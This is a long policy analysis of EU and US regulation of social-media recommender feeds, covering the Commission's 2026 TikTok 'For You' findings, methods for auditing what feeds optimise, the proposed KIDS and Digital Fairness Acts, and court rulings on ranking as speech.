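On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about "For You", the feed TikTok shows when people open the app. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials told journalists EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere. The February and July findings had also mentioned recommender systems, but as one feature among several. The November findings are entirely about the ranking, and one official said the case was "addressing a business model".

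According to the European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission objects to this when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Someone who keeps watching them may be unwell, but the system, in the press release's words, "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Officials call the result a rabbit hole, a chain of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes much of the press release.

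The investigators deliberately looked at videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. Martin's examples are "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. One such video may do no harm, but the Commission argues that hundreds can. TikTok could not solve the problem by removing videos, because no single video is at fault. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, along with internal documents and data, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

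Amnesty International's research supports the same conclusion. Dittmer reports that the feed could take a child's account from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok has repeatedly disputed Amnesty's findings. The findings are good evidence that the feed can narrow quickly, but they don't measure how many real users this happens to or how much worse those users feel.

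The case also faces the free speech objection because the videos are lawful. Keller complained that "design" is often a euphemism for rules about legal speech, and here a regulator wants TikTok to show some people fewer videos on certain legal subjects. Officials reply that they are not asking it to remove anything. The objection is stronger against a limit on repeated dieting videos than against a ban on using viewing time to rank videos. The ban would treat every video alike, but the limit would require someone to decide which subjects are risky.

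The Commission considers that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes, and that it did not take proportionate, reasonable and effective measures against them. In its view, TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed do not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's wish to see less of something.

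### What the Commission asked TikTok to change

The press release, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, gives four examples of changes:

- lean more on what people explicitly say they want
- stop using viewing time to choose videos
- put the controls where people can find them, and simplify them
- test the algorithm at regular intervals.

Martin's account of the first change goes further than the Commission's press release. He reports that the Commission wants recommendations based on what users say they want "rather than" on implicit signals such as viewing time. In the press release, the Commission asks TikTok only to rely *more* on stated preferences, and viewing time is the only signal it would have TikTok switch off. TikTok could do both and still count likes and shares. All four changes are examples rather than orders, and the Commission introduced them as its view "at this stage of the investigation".

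An invented formula shows what the first two changes could do:

score = 0.02 × predicted seconds of viewing + probability of a like − penalty if the user asked for less of this subject

Suppose the system predicts that a user will watch a dieting video for 40 seconds, with a 10% chance of a like. For a music video, it predicts 15 seconds and a 6% chance.

| Ranking | Dieting video | Music video | First |
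|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time counts; the user asked for less dieting, penalty 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Dieting |
| The same, with the penalty doubled to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Music |
| Viewing time off, penalty 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.06 | Music |
| Viewing time off; the user never asked for less | 0.10 | 0.06 | Dieting |

In the first row, as in the Commission's complaint, the user has pressed "not interested", but the expected viewing time outweighs the penalty. Either change puts the music video first for this user. But in the last row, the user has never pressed the button, and the dieting video still ranks first on likes alone.

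Few people use most recommender controls, so the last row may describe most of the people the Commission wants to protect. Someone in the middle of a depressive episode is perhaps especially unlikely to look for a settings page. TikTok would have to ask people what they want, as YouTube does with its surveys, instead of waiting for them to say. It would then have to predict the answers of everyone it did not ask, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such predictions can be poor.

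TikTok could also comply with the wording of an order against using "viewing time" without changing its ranking much. If it dropped viewing time but predicted whether someone would finish a video or watch it twice, it would be using nearly the same information. The order would have to cover close substitutes, and someone would have to notice them.

The Commission has ruled out a harm and, by asking for explicit preferences, also said what the feed should rely on instead. This supports Stray, Halevy and colleagues' argument that a system cannot avoid "bad" without some idea of "good". The Commission's idea of "good" is close to Moehring and colleagues' long-term value and does not cover accuracy or bridging.

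TikTok rejected the findings. Its spokesperson said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company has not publicly said which statements it considers wrong, but it can do so in its formal reply.

The process is slow. IT-Online's reprint of the February press release shows that the Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and that they already covered rabbit holes. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on rabbit holes. Isola told Stokel-Walker that in earlier cases the stage after such findings had lasted a year or more. If that stage takes as long here, a decision will not come before late 2027.

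### TikTok's own assessment of repetition

TikTok had already identified the problem the Commission describes. In its 2025 risk report, which Isola examines in detail, TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme. It accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that watching such videos repeatedly may harm well-being even if each one follows the rules.

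TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are acceptable in small amounts but may become a problem when repeated. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". That description would fit a model that allowed three dieting videos in a row or one that allowed thirty.

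The ratings in the report are equally hard to use. TikTok gives a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", which includes repeated videos along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. A reader can't tell whether dispersion contributed to the improvement, or whether the risk from repetition fell at all.

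TikTok bases the lower rating partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. Even if the company removed every forbidden video within a minute, a lonely teenager could still receive fifty permitted videos about loneliness in one evening, and the removal figures would not reflect it. TikTok also reports how many people adopt the tools it offers users, but this does not show whether their feeds change.

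TikTok may have better evidence than it published. It could also argue that publishing the limit would help people evade it, for instance by labelling a dieting video as a cookery lesson. This would justify keeping the exact limit confidential, but TikTok could still publish how much repetition fell after it began using the models.

### How to test dispersion

Isola argues that effectiveness depends on outcomes. For rabbit holes, the outcome is how often and for how long people receive successive recommendations that do harm through repetition. An auditor could start with users who have recently watched several videos on a sensitive theme and count how many of their next 100 recommendations share that theme. They would also record the longest unbroken run and how many days the pattern lasts.

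Counting only the runs would be misleading, because in this invented example two versions of dispersion break up the runs equally well but only one reduces the total.

| Rule | Dieting videos in the next 100 | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| No dispersion | 30 | 10 |
| Never two in a row | 30 | 1 |
| At most one in any ten | 10 | 1 |

An average can also fall without any improvement for the most exposed users. Suppose 98% of users see one dieting video in every 100 and the other 2% see 50. The average is 1.98. If TikTok halves the figure for the 98% and leaves the 2% unchanged, the average falls by 25%, to 1.49. The measure should therefore be the share of users above some high level, such as 20 in every 100.

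The auditor needs a comparison group to know whether dispersion caused a fall. TikTok seems to have had one. Martin, citing Bloomberg, describes an internal TikTok review of a control group of about 10% of users. The company had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

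Nobody can know whether the withheld changes would have made a difference to him. But the case is a serious problem for the long holdouts that Moehring and colleagues recommend, because some people would go without a safety measure for a year. A safer design would compare standard and stronger dispersion among adults for a few weeks, and stop early if one group fared worse. The Commission could also ask TikTok for whatever it learned from the 10%.

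A full test would include a survey, because fewer repeated videos would not prove that people felt better. The survey would have to focus on people at risk. Stray and colleagues' rankers had no clear effect on well-being among ordinary users, but a harm to one person in fifty may barely change the average.

The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their systems to pass. That is a sensible response to Goodhart's law, but it strengthens Dittmer's complaint that companies do not know what standard they have to meet. The Commission could publish the measure and the level it considers acceptable, and keep secret only the themes and accounts it uses in a given test.

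### Requests and actual changes

By early December 2026 the Commission appeared to have adopted no final decision on how any platform ranks its feed. Its requests so far are these:

| Case | Requested change to recommendations | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X, extended January 2026 | None published | Investigation |
| TikTok, addictive design, February 2026 | Adapt the recommender system | Preliminary findings |
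| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design, July 2026 | Make it less engagement-oriented | Preliminary findings |
| TikTok, minors' accounts, July 2026 | Stop recommending minors' videos to others | Preliminary findings |
| TikTok, For You, November 2026 | Rely more on explicit preferences, switch off viewing time, test regularly | Preliminary findings |
| Instagram and Facebook, rabbit holes | None published | Investigation |

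Platforms have made some changes under the Act, but to parts of their services other than ranking. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw its TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU. The programme had given people points for watching and liking videos. In December 2025 TikTok settled another part of the Commission's investigation with commitments on advertising transparency. The fine against X that month concerned its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Dutch changes to Meta's apps came from a private lawsuit over the right to choose a feed.

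TikTok Lite is the best evidence that the risk duties can work quickly. After the Commission threatened to suspend the app's rewards, TikTok gave them up within about four months of launching them in France and Spain. But withdrawing a new feature from two countries is much easier than replacing the ranking that made the main app popular.

The Act cannot have been TikTok's original reason for its dispersion models. TikTok was already testing measures of this kind by February 2022, when Nasca was in the control group, and the risk duties did not apply to the company until August 2023. The Act may still have led TikTok to strengthen the models or describe them in public.

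The absence of decisions does not prove that the duties have had no effect, because companies sometimes change a product before a decision to improve their position. A company could have lowered the weight of viewing time in its EU feed without telling anyone. It would have good reason to tell the Commission, though, and in its public findings the Commission describes feeds that still rely heavily on engagement.

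All the requests in the table come from cases about well-being or the safety of minors. The Act also lists risks to civic discourse and elections, and in December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, the Commission opened an inquiry into how TikTok had managed election risks linked to its recommender system. Harm to individuals is easier to pursue because investigators can follow what one feed shows and ask a psychiatrist about the likely effect. Showing harm to public debate would require agreement on what healthy debate looks like. The duties have therefore done least for the aims that most interest advocates of accuracy, deliberation and bridging.

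### Two proposals for more specific rules

The Commission is also trying to write some of its demands into new law. On 17 September 2026 it proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 for opening one's own social media account. Article 10 covers recommender systems for anyone under 18. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, platforms would have to give "priority and primary weight" to users' stated preferences and switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals such as viewing time.

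Officials told Martin that their TikTok investigation directly inspired the rule. He describes it as a ban on relying *solely* on engagement signals, which would be much weaker than the version Rijo describes. A platform could comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight. Rijo's version would at least require stated preferences to count for more than anything else.

Even "primary weight" needs a definition, because a large weight on a signal that hardly varies has little effect. If most teenagers never state a preference, the signal is zero for nearly every video, and other signals will determine the order. The proposal might address this indirectly by also requiring platforms to evaluate their recommendations by quality, safety and mental-health outcomes.

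The proposal would change who has to prove what. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must show that a company's measures are inadequate, which took it more than two years in TikTok's case. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said of the KIDS Act that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". Article 10 would also spare the Commission from having to prove in each case that viewing time is linked to harm, because that signal would be off by default for every minor on every platform.

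These rules could also affect adults. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the design duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult who has not proved her age would therefore get the feed designed for minors. If many adults did not prove their age, the rule could change more feeds than the right to opt out of profiling has. Platforms would have a strong commercial reason to check everyone's age, because they could go back to ranking the feeds of confirmed adults for engagement.

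The legal scholar Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the KIDS Act deals almost entirely with the design of services rather than their content. This lets the EU use its powers over the internal market and avoid national differences over what is suitable for children. However, the Act does not completely separate design from content. Rijo reports that platforms would also have to keep minors away from suggested content that becomes risky through repetition, and they cannot do that without sorting lawful videos by subject.

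The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, would apply to consumers of all ages. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations for digital services, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that, together with the KIDS Act, the proposal would bring the term "addictive design" into the binding provisions of an EU law for the first time.

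*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal relies on an off switch for addictive features. Isola expected it to cover features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at EDRi argues that the proposal leaves too much to users. Experience with non-profiled feeds supports her, because an off switch helps only those who find it and keep using it. The Commission estimates that the package would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time, but that presumably depends on how many people do so.

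The European Parliament and the member states must agree to both proposals and may change them. If the proposals became law as drafted, platforms would have to put a 17-year-old's stated preferences first in her feed. An adult who had proved her age could turn off autoplay, but that would not change how the platform picked her next video.

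## Can an outsider tell what a feed is optimised for?

The proposed KIDS Act would have platforms give "primary weight" to users' stated preferences, and the European Commission wants TikTok to stop choosing videos by viewing time. Someone will have to check whether a platform complies. Unlike a switch in an app, a ranking objective isn't visible on the screen, so an outsider has to find it in the code, infer it from the feed, or test what the feed does without trying to identify the objective.

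### Reading the code

Outsiders rarely read the code of an algorithm they are auditing. Only one of the 176 audits in a 2025 review inspected source code, and that audit dealt with news apps. Bekavac and Mayer's November 2026 audit of X worked through a release of about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services.

The researchers started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, until they found its source in the release or found that it depended on something outside the release. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help follow references and checked the results themselves. They also confirmed that each component was connected to the system that builds the feed. X had left three disused pipelines from 2023 in the release, with 36 references to settings that it no longer defines. Without this check, the researchers would have mistaken those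 settings for ones X had withheld.

They graded each component by how much an outsider can inspect, and found 13 dead ends, where working code depends on something X withheld.

| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The removal of posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II | The logic, but not the values X uses | The discount for posts from strangers | 3 |
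| III | That the code calls a model or service, but not how it works | The model that predicts engagement | 6 |
| IV | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

Bekavac and Mayer place the components that filter and rank posts on X in the two least inspectable grades. The ranking weights are slightly easier to inspect, at grade II. The published code names 30 of these weights but sets them all to zero, and X supplies the real values while the system runs. X can also give different values to different groups of users, so the platform may have several objectives at once.

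The audit shows how a feed can keep favouring certain posts even when its code no longer explicitly boosts them. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or no longer ran, but the ranking model still received each author's paid status as an input. The model may have learned to raise subscribers' posts, lower them or ignore the status. X would comply with a ban on explicit boosts, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the model was still favouring subscribers.

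These findings apply to the September 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten system that X has published since January 2026. X later released that system's weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X uses them.

### Language models inside the ranker

When X switches the feature on, the 2025 system attaches 13 annotations from its language model, Grok, to each post, including whether it is spam, violent, low quality or "slop". Filters can then remove posts based on some of these annotations. The published code contains the filters but doesn't define "spam" or "low quality", because Grok makes those judgements using prompts and a model that X has not released.

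Older classifiers were also partly hidden, but they produced the same label every time they were run on the same post, which a language model may not do. Suppose Grok labels a borderline post as spam in 30% of runs, and X runs it once and stores the label. An auditor who runs the same model with the same prompt will get a different label from X's 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though nobody has done anything wrong.

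Publishing the prompts and the model would therefore help an auditor, but it wouldn't make individual decisions reproducible. The auditor would also need the stored labels for thousands of posts. If X had marked 45% of such borderline posts as spam, and repeated runs with the published prompts and model marked 30%, the auditor would have reason to suspect that X used a different prompt or model.

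Grok's annotations include a post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it served to each viewer, and the release does not show what other systems do with those logs.

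X's newer ranking model has no hand-made features, so an auditor has fewer named inputs to examine. Meta is moving in the same direction. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was merging language models with the systems that recommend posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### The audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. Each company selects and pays its auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. One duty it examines is letting users choose between recommender options.

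| Platform and auditor | What the auditors did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Positive |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Sought evidence that the options had worked throughout the period, and could not get enough | Negative |

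The YouTube test at least examined what the system recommended, although the auditors did not report how much the choice changed the recommendations. A switch that did nothing could have passed the test on Facebook and Instagram. EY found Meta's option "directly and easily accessible", but in October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make it so in several parts of its apps. The apps may have changed after the audit period ended in June 2024, but EY seems to have applied a low standard.

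KPMG was the most candid about what it could not verify, and its client got the worst result. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy". They gave no accuracy figure and reached a positive conclusion. If this pattern continues, companies that choose their own auditors have a reason to avoid candid ones.

The auditors followed an assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers and observed procedures. These methods suit a ledger, which changes only when someone edits it, better than a ranking model that is repeatedly retrained. However, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

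### Watching the feed from outside

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to make more use of test accounts, programs that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. Researchers can run these accounts for weeks without the company's help and vary one thing at a time. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a study in which researchers trained 100,000 YouTube accounts by having each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. YouTube then recommended biased and increasingly radical videos to the accounts, especially the right-leaning ones.

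Real people behave less consistently than test accounts, and some platforms may recognise test accounts and respond to them differently. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that current audits of this kind are hard to replicate.

To test whether a platform profiles minors, Solarova and colleagues propose running accounts aged 14 to 17 and accounts aged 18 to 25, with the same interests, for 20 days. They would conclude that it does unless the younger accounts see fewer personalised advertisements by a statistically significant margin. But a small test often misses a real difference, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail because the auditor used too few accounts.

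Donated data come from real people, who install a plug-in that copies what they see. Volunteers are rarely typical users, and researchers seldom get the years of viewing history that shaped the recommendations. Asking the platform for its reasons does not solve this, because its explanations can be wrong. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

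Even a perfect record of a feed would not reveal its weights. In the earlier example, an outsider who saw post B above post A, and knew the predicted likes and replies for both, could work out only that a reply counts for more than 1.33 likes. It might count for 2 or 27. Comparing more pairs of posts would narrow the range, but outsiders don't have the predictions, which differ for every user.

### What researchers can request

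Article 40 of the Act can help outsiders overcome some of these limits. Regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender systems, and vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks. The article neither mentions nor excludes source code.

What Bekavac and Mayer could not find out shows researchers what to request. To learn whether X favours paying users, for example, a researcher could request the scores of matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off. Researchers could also request the weights in use, the history of experiments on those weights, and a list of the pipelines that actually run.

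The campaign group People vs Big Tech also wants platforms to disclose each model's input features and its loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Together, the loss function and the weights almost fully describe the objective, but only as it stands on the day the company supplies them.

### Testing a rule without seeing the objective

An auditor can test whether a feed complies with some rules without knowing what the feed is optimised for. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) designed a procedure for testing any rule that requires two specified users to see similar feeds. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in the characteristic the rule covers, runs the platform's system on both and compares their feeds. If the rule were that COVID-19 advice must not depend on a user's politics, the two users would differ only in political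 leaning.

The Commission's request about viewing time fits this form. An auditor could invent two users with identical likes, shares and searches, except that one has lingered over dieting videos. If TikTok ignores viewing time, their feeds should be alike. The auditor should also let the users differ in whatever follows from lingering, such as how many videos each finished, so that the test would detect a platform that had replaced viewing time with a close substitute.

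Cen and Shah treat each feed as a random sample of m posts. The auditor estimates the mix of posts behind each feed and fails the platform if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the simplest case, only the share of one type of video matters, p in the first feed and q in the second. The platform then fails if

(p − q)² ÷ [p × (1 − p)] ≥ (2 ÷ m) × 3.84

The figure 3.84 keeps the rate of false alarms at about 5%.

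| Dieting videos, first user | Second user | Left-hand side | 100 videos (limit 0.077) | 1,000 videos (limit 0.0077) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| 50% | 58% | 0.026 | Pass | Fail |
| 5% | 13% | 0.135 | Fail | Fail |

With 100 videos, a gap of 8 percentage points passes when half the first feed is about dieting but fails when only 5% is. Varied feeds are harder to tell apart, so a platform has a reason to add variety. Cen and Shah prove that in some conditions a platform can pass by doing this without doing worse on its own objective. They see this as a benefit because, under the COVID-19 rule, people on each side would also receive advice from the other side's outlets. For dieting videos it is a flaw, because TikTok could pass by filling half of everyone's feed with them.

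The procedure also guarantees that if the best available test cannot distinguish the feeds, nobody could use two otherwise identical people's later decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, to work out which feed each had seen. This is because the invented users' histories can affect their decisions only through the feeds they see. The auditor needs no data about real users to establish this. The proof covers very long feeds and assumes that the system draws each post independently, whereas real systems often space out similar posts.

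Auditors would face some practical problems. The company must give them a way to run invented histories through its real system. Someone must also choose the features that describe each post, and Cen and Shah warn that badly chosen features could make the rule ineffective. Repeated tests also produce false alarms. With 100 pairs and a 5% error rate, a compliant platform has a 99% chance of failing at least once, so the auditor should tolerate a set share of failures.

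The main limit of this kind of test is that it can check whether a feed depends on something it must not, but not what the feed is optimised for. A feed ranked purely for engagement can pass. In a later paper, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) instead compare the feed with a reference, which is what the user would see without filtering, such as Twitter's chronological timeline. In principle, a regulator could test for a positive aim by using a bridging feed as the reference, but it would first have to build one.

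### Starting from a harm

Meßmer and Degeling propose that auditors turn a broad risk, such as harm to mental well-being, into a scenario specific enough to test. Auditors would identify the people affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. In their example, TikTok's "For You" feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis, which might worsen a mental health crisis among young adults.

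The auditors then list possible measurements and rank them by difficulty and by how much of the scenario each can detect. Scraping can show how many self-harm videos TikTok carries, test accounts can show whether the feed concentrates them, and interviews can show how people experience them. Each method covers one part of the scenario, so Meßmer and Degeling recommend combining several.

They sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority and refuse to multiply a probability by a severity score, since any number for lost self-esteem would be largely arbitrary. A named scenario is also harder to manipulate than the single set of ratings that TikTok gave to several harms in its risk report. Auditors can repeat the same test next year or on another platform. But they will find only the harms they look for, and most of these measurements cannot show that the ranking caused the harm.

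### A compliance test with a held-out group

To show that a ranking causes an effect, someone has to give similar people different rankings at random. Twitter did this when it introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016 and kept a control group without it. Its researchers later found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The experiment could not explain why, but outside researchers then scraped tweets and suggested that right-wing politicians attracted more interactions, partly from people mocking them.

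A regulator could use the same design to check compliance. Suppose it orders a platform to recommend at least a quarter fewer videos on subjects that users have asked to see less of. The platform changes its ranking for most users but keeps the old one for a group that the auditor picks at random. The measure is how many of each user's next 100 recommendations are about the rejected subject. Under the old ranking, say, the average is 12, with a standard deviation of 15 between users.

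For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the new ranking lowers the average from 12 to 9, the difference is 3 and each group needs 15.7 × 25, or about 400 people. But a significant result would show only that the average fell, while the order requires it to fall by at least a quarter, to 9 or less. If the new ranking cuts the average to 8, the auditor has to distinguish 8 from 9. That takes about 2,800 people per group, after allowing for uncertainty in the old average too.

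| Question | Real effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the number fall? | From 12 to 9 | 400 |
| Did it fall by at least a quarter? | From 12 to 8 | 2,800 |
| Do people feel better? | 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 |

If the new ranking cut the number by exactly a quarter, no sample would be large enough to prove reliably that it had met the target. The order therefore has to specify whether the platform must prove that it met the target or the regulator must prove that it didn't.

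The sample size is the number of people rather than videos. Four hundred people receive 40,000 recommendations, but each person's recommendations resemble one another, so counting them as separate observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. Surveys must include even more people because many won't answer. If one person in ten answers, the test of well-being requires about 390,000 invitations per group, which the largest platforms could send but a small one could not.

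The platform still supplies the data, so the auditor should check some of the records against copies from users' own phones. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The platform can keep its formula secret and change it daily during the test, as long as the rejected videos become rarer.

### Monitors

One test shows how a feed behaved during one period. For longer supervision, the European Commission has tried using a trustee. In June 2025 it made commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of AliExpress's recommender system. Any breach of these commitments is a breach of the Digital Services Act, according to the Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*. An independent Monitoring Trustee oversees the commitments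 and, according to the law journal eucrim, writes to the Commission once a year.

A trustee can check only what a company has promised. AliExpress promised a "user-friendly option" on personalisation and a plain-language account of how it recommends products. In *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, Chapman (2025) objects that these promises set no measurable goal and says the company should disclose its input data and weights. He also wants outside verification alongside the internal team that AliExpress agreed to set up.

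By late July 2026 the Commission had also fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) lists the failings, including a poor assessment of how the recommender and advertising systems helped such products spread. AliExpress is a shop rather than a social feed, and it has reportedly said it will appeal. The decision is still an important precedent because the Commission penalised a company for not properly examining what its recommender did, which a regulator can establish without working out what the recommender is optimised for.

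In their framework for US courts, the Knight-Georgetown Institute and its partners recommend a stronger kind of monitor, with the authority to audit the company. The framework also calls for holdout experiments and independent surveys. It would protect outside researchers from legal action and put company documents in a public archive. US lawsuits could also reveal objectives, since more of them now reach the stage at which plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Outsiders know how many points Facebook gave a comment only because documents were leaked.

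The European Commission is also building its own expertise. Its 2025 tender, *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, sought surveys and observations of how people use recommender systems, while the Commission's algorithm experts develop new methods for analysing them. Records of how people scroll, pause and skip could help make test accounts more lifelike. The Commission's *Support contract on transparency requirements for recommender systems* (2025), which appears to be the same contract, had a budget of €142,000.

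### Secrets, privacy and spam

Companies treat weights and experiments as trade secrets. This is a reason to limit who sees them, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator, which can read them in confidence. X has published its weights, and a rival could do little with them without X's trained model and data. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission protects a real secret, so someone with access has to decide.

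Privacy is a stronger objection to some methods than to others. A donated feed contains posts by people who never agreed to take part, and a list of the subjects someone has rejected may reveal an illness. Cen and Shah's procedure avoids most of these problems because the users are invented and the auditor can delete the descriptions of posts afterwards. In the held-out test, the platform could do the counting itself and give the auditor one number per person, plus the few records the auditor checks.

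The best argument against publishing everything is that it would help spammers. If X disclosed exactly what Grok labels as spam, spammers would write posts that just escaped the label. This argument is weaker for the main ranking weights, because people who depend on a feed work those out from experience. Polish and Spanish parties, for example, adapted to Facebook's weights without seeing them. A law could require platforms to publish the weights on likes, replies and viewing time, and let only inspectors see the rules for catching spam.

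## Who may choose a feed's values?

Even if auditors could measure a feed perfectly, someone would still have to decide what it should aim for. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits the state's power to make that decision. China's government has set aims for feeds in its rules. Canada's Parliament asked online services to promote Canadian content, but barred the regulator from requiring a specific algorithm.

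### Ranking as speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. Texas barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

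The majority also explained that when a platform uses its content rules to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order, it makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does. The right to free speech bars a state from overriding those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

This is a serious obstacle to a law that requires bridging. The Court objected to Texas's purpose of changing the mix of speech on the platforms. A bridging law would have a similar purpose even if, as its supporters could argue, it names no viewpoint and rewards any post that both sides approve of.

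In a footnote, the opinion declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standard for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to them. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what is hateful. The same question could arise for X, which has Grok label posts as "slop". Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the part of the opinion about feeds, so her doubts could decide a later case.

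The Florida case is still going. According to the technology writer Masnick, the trial judge reaffirmed in June 2026 that the First Amendment protects content moderation, but declined to rule for either side without a trial.

### California's limit on profiling

California's SB 976, a 2024 law on social media addiction, raises the question that the Supreme Court left open. Unless a parent consents, a service may not use information about a known minor or the minor's device to choose which posts to show them. From January 2027, services must also assess users' ages. Minors can still search, and they can still receive posts from creators they have expressly asked to see.

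The law does not forbid ranking by engagement. A platform could probably show every teenager in California the most popular videos of the day, much as TikTok's non-profiled feed does in the EU, because that ranking does not depend on who is watching.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, placed algorithms on a spectrum. An algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, while one that merely gives users what they appear to want probably is not. The court needed to know how each company's system worked, so NetChoice could not bring this free-speech claim for its members. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued individually, and Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its expressive choices affect all of its feeds.

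In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the district judge, Edward Davila, refused to block the feed rules. The companies had argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that a predictive model selects what "this" is. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company that recommends cat videos is not making a judgment about cats in the way that a company that bans hate speech is judging hate speech to be bad.

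The companies also pointed out that people had chosen engagement as the goal. Davila found that the companies had not shown this choice to be expressive. If higher courts agree, lawmakers will have much more freedom to restrict engagement ranking. But under this reasoning, a ban on using personal data would be easier to defend than an order to pursue another aim. A state that required bridging would be telling companies which posts deserve attention, and Davila treated that kind of judgement as expression.

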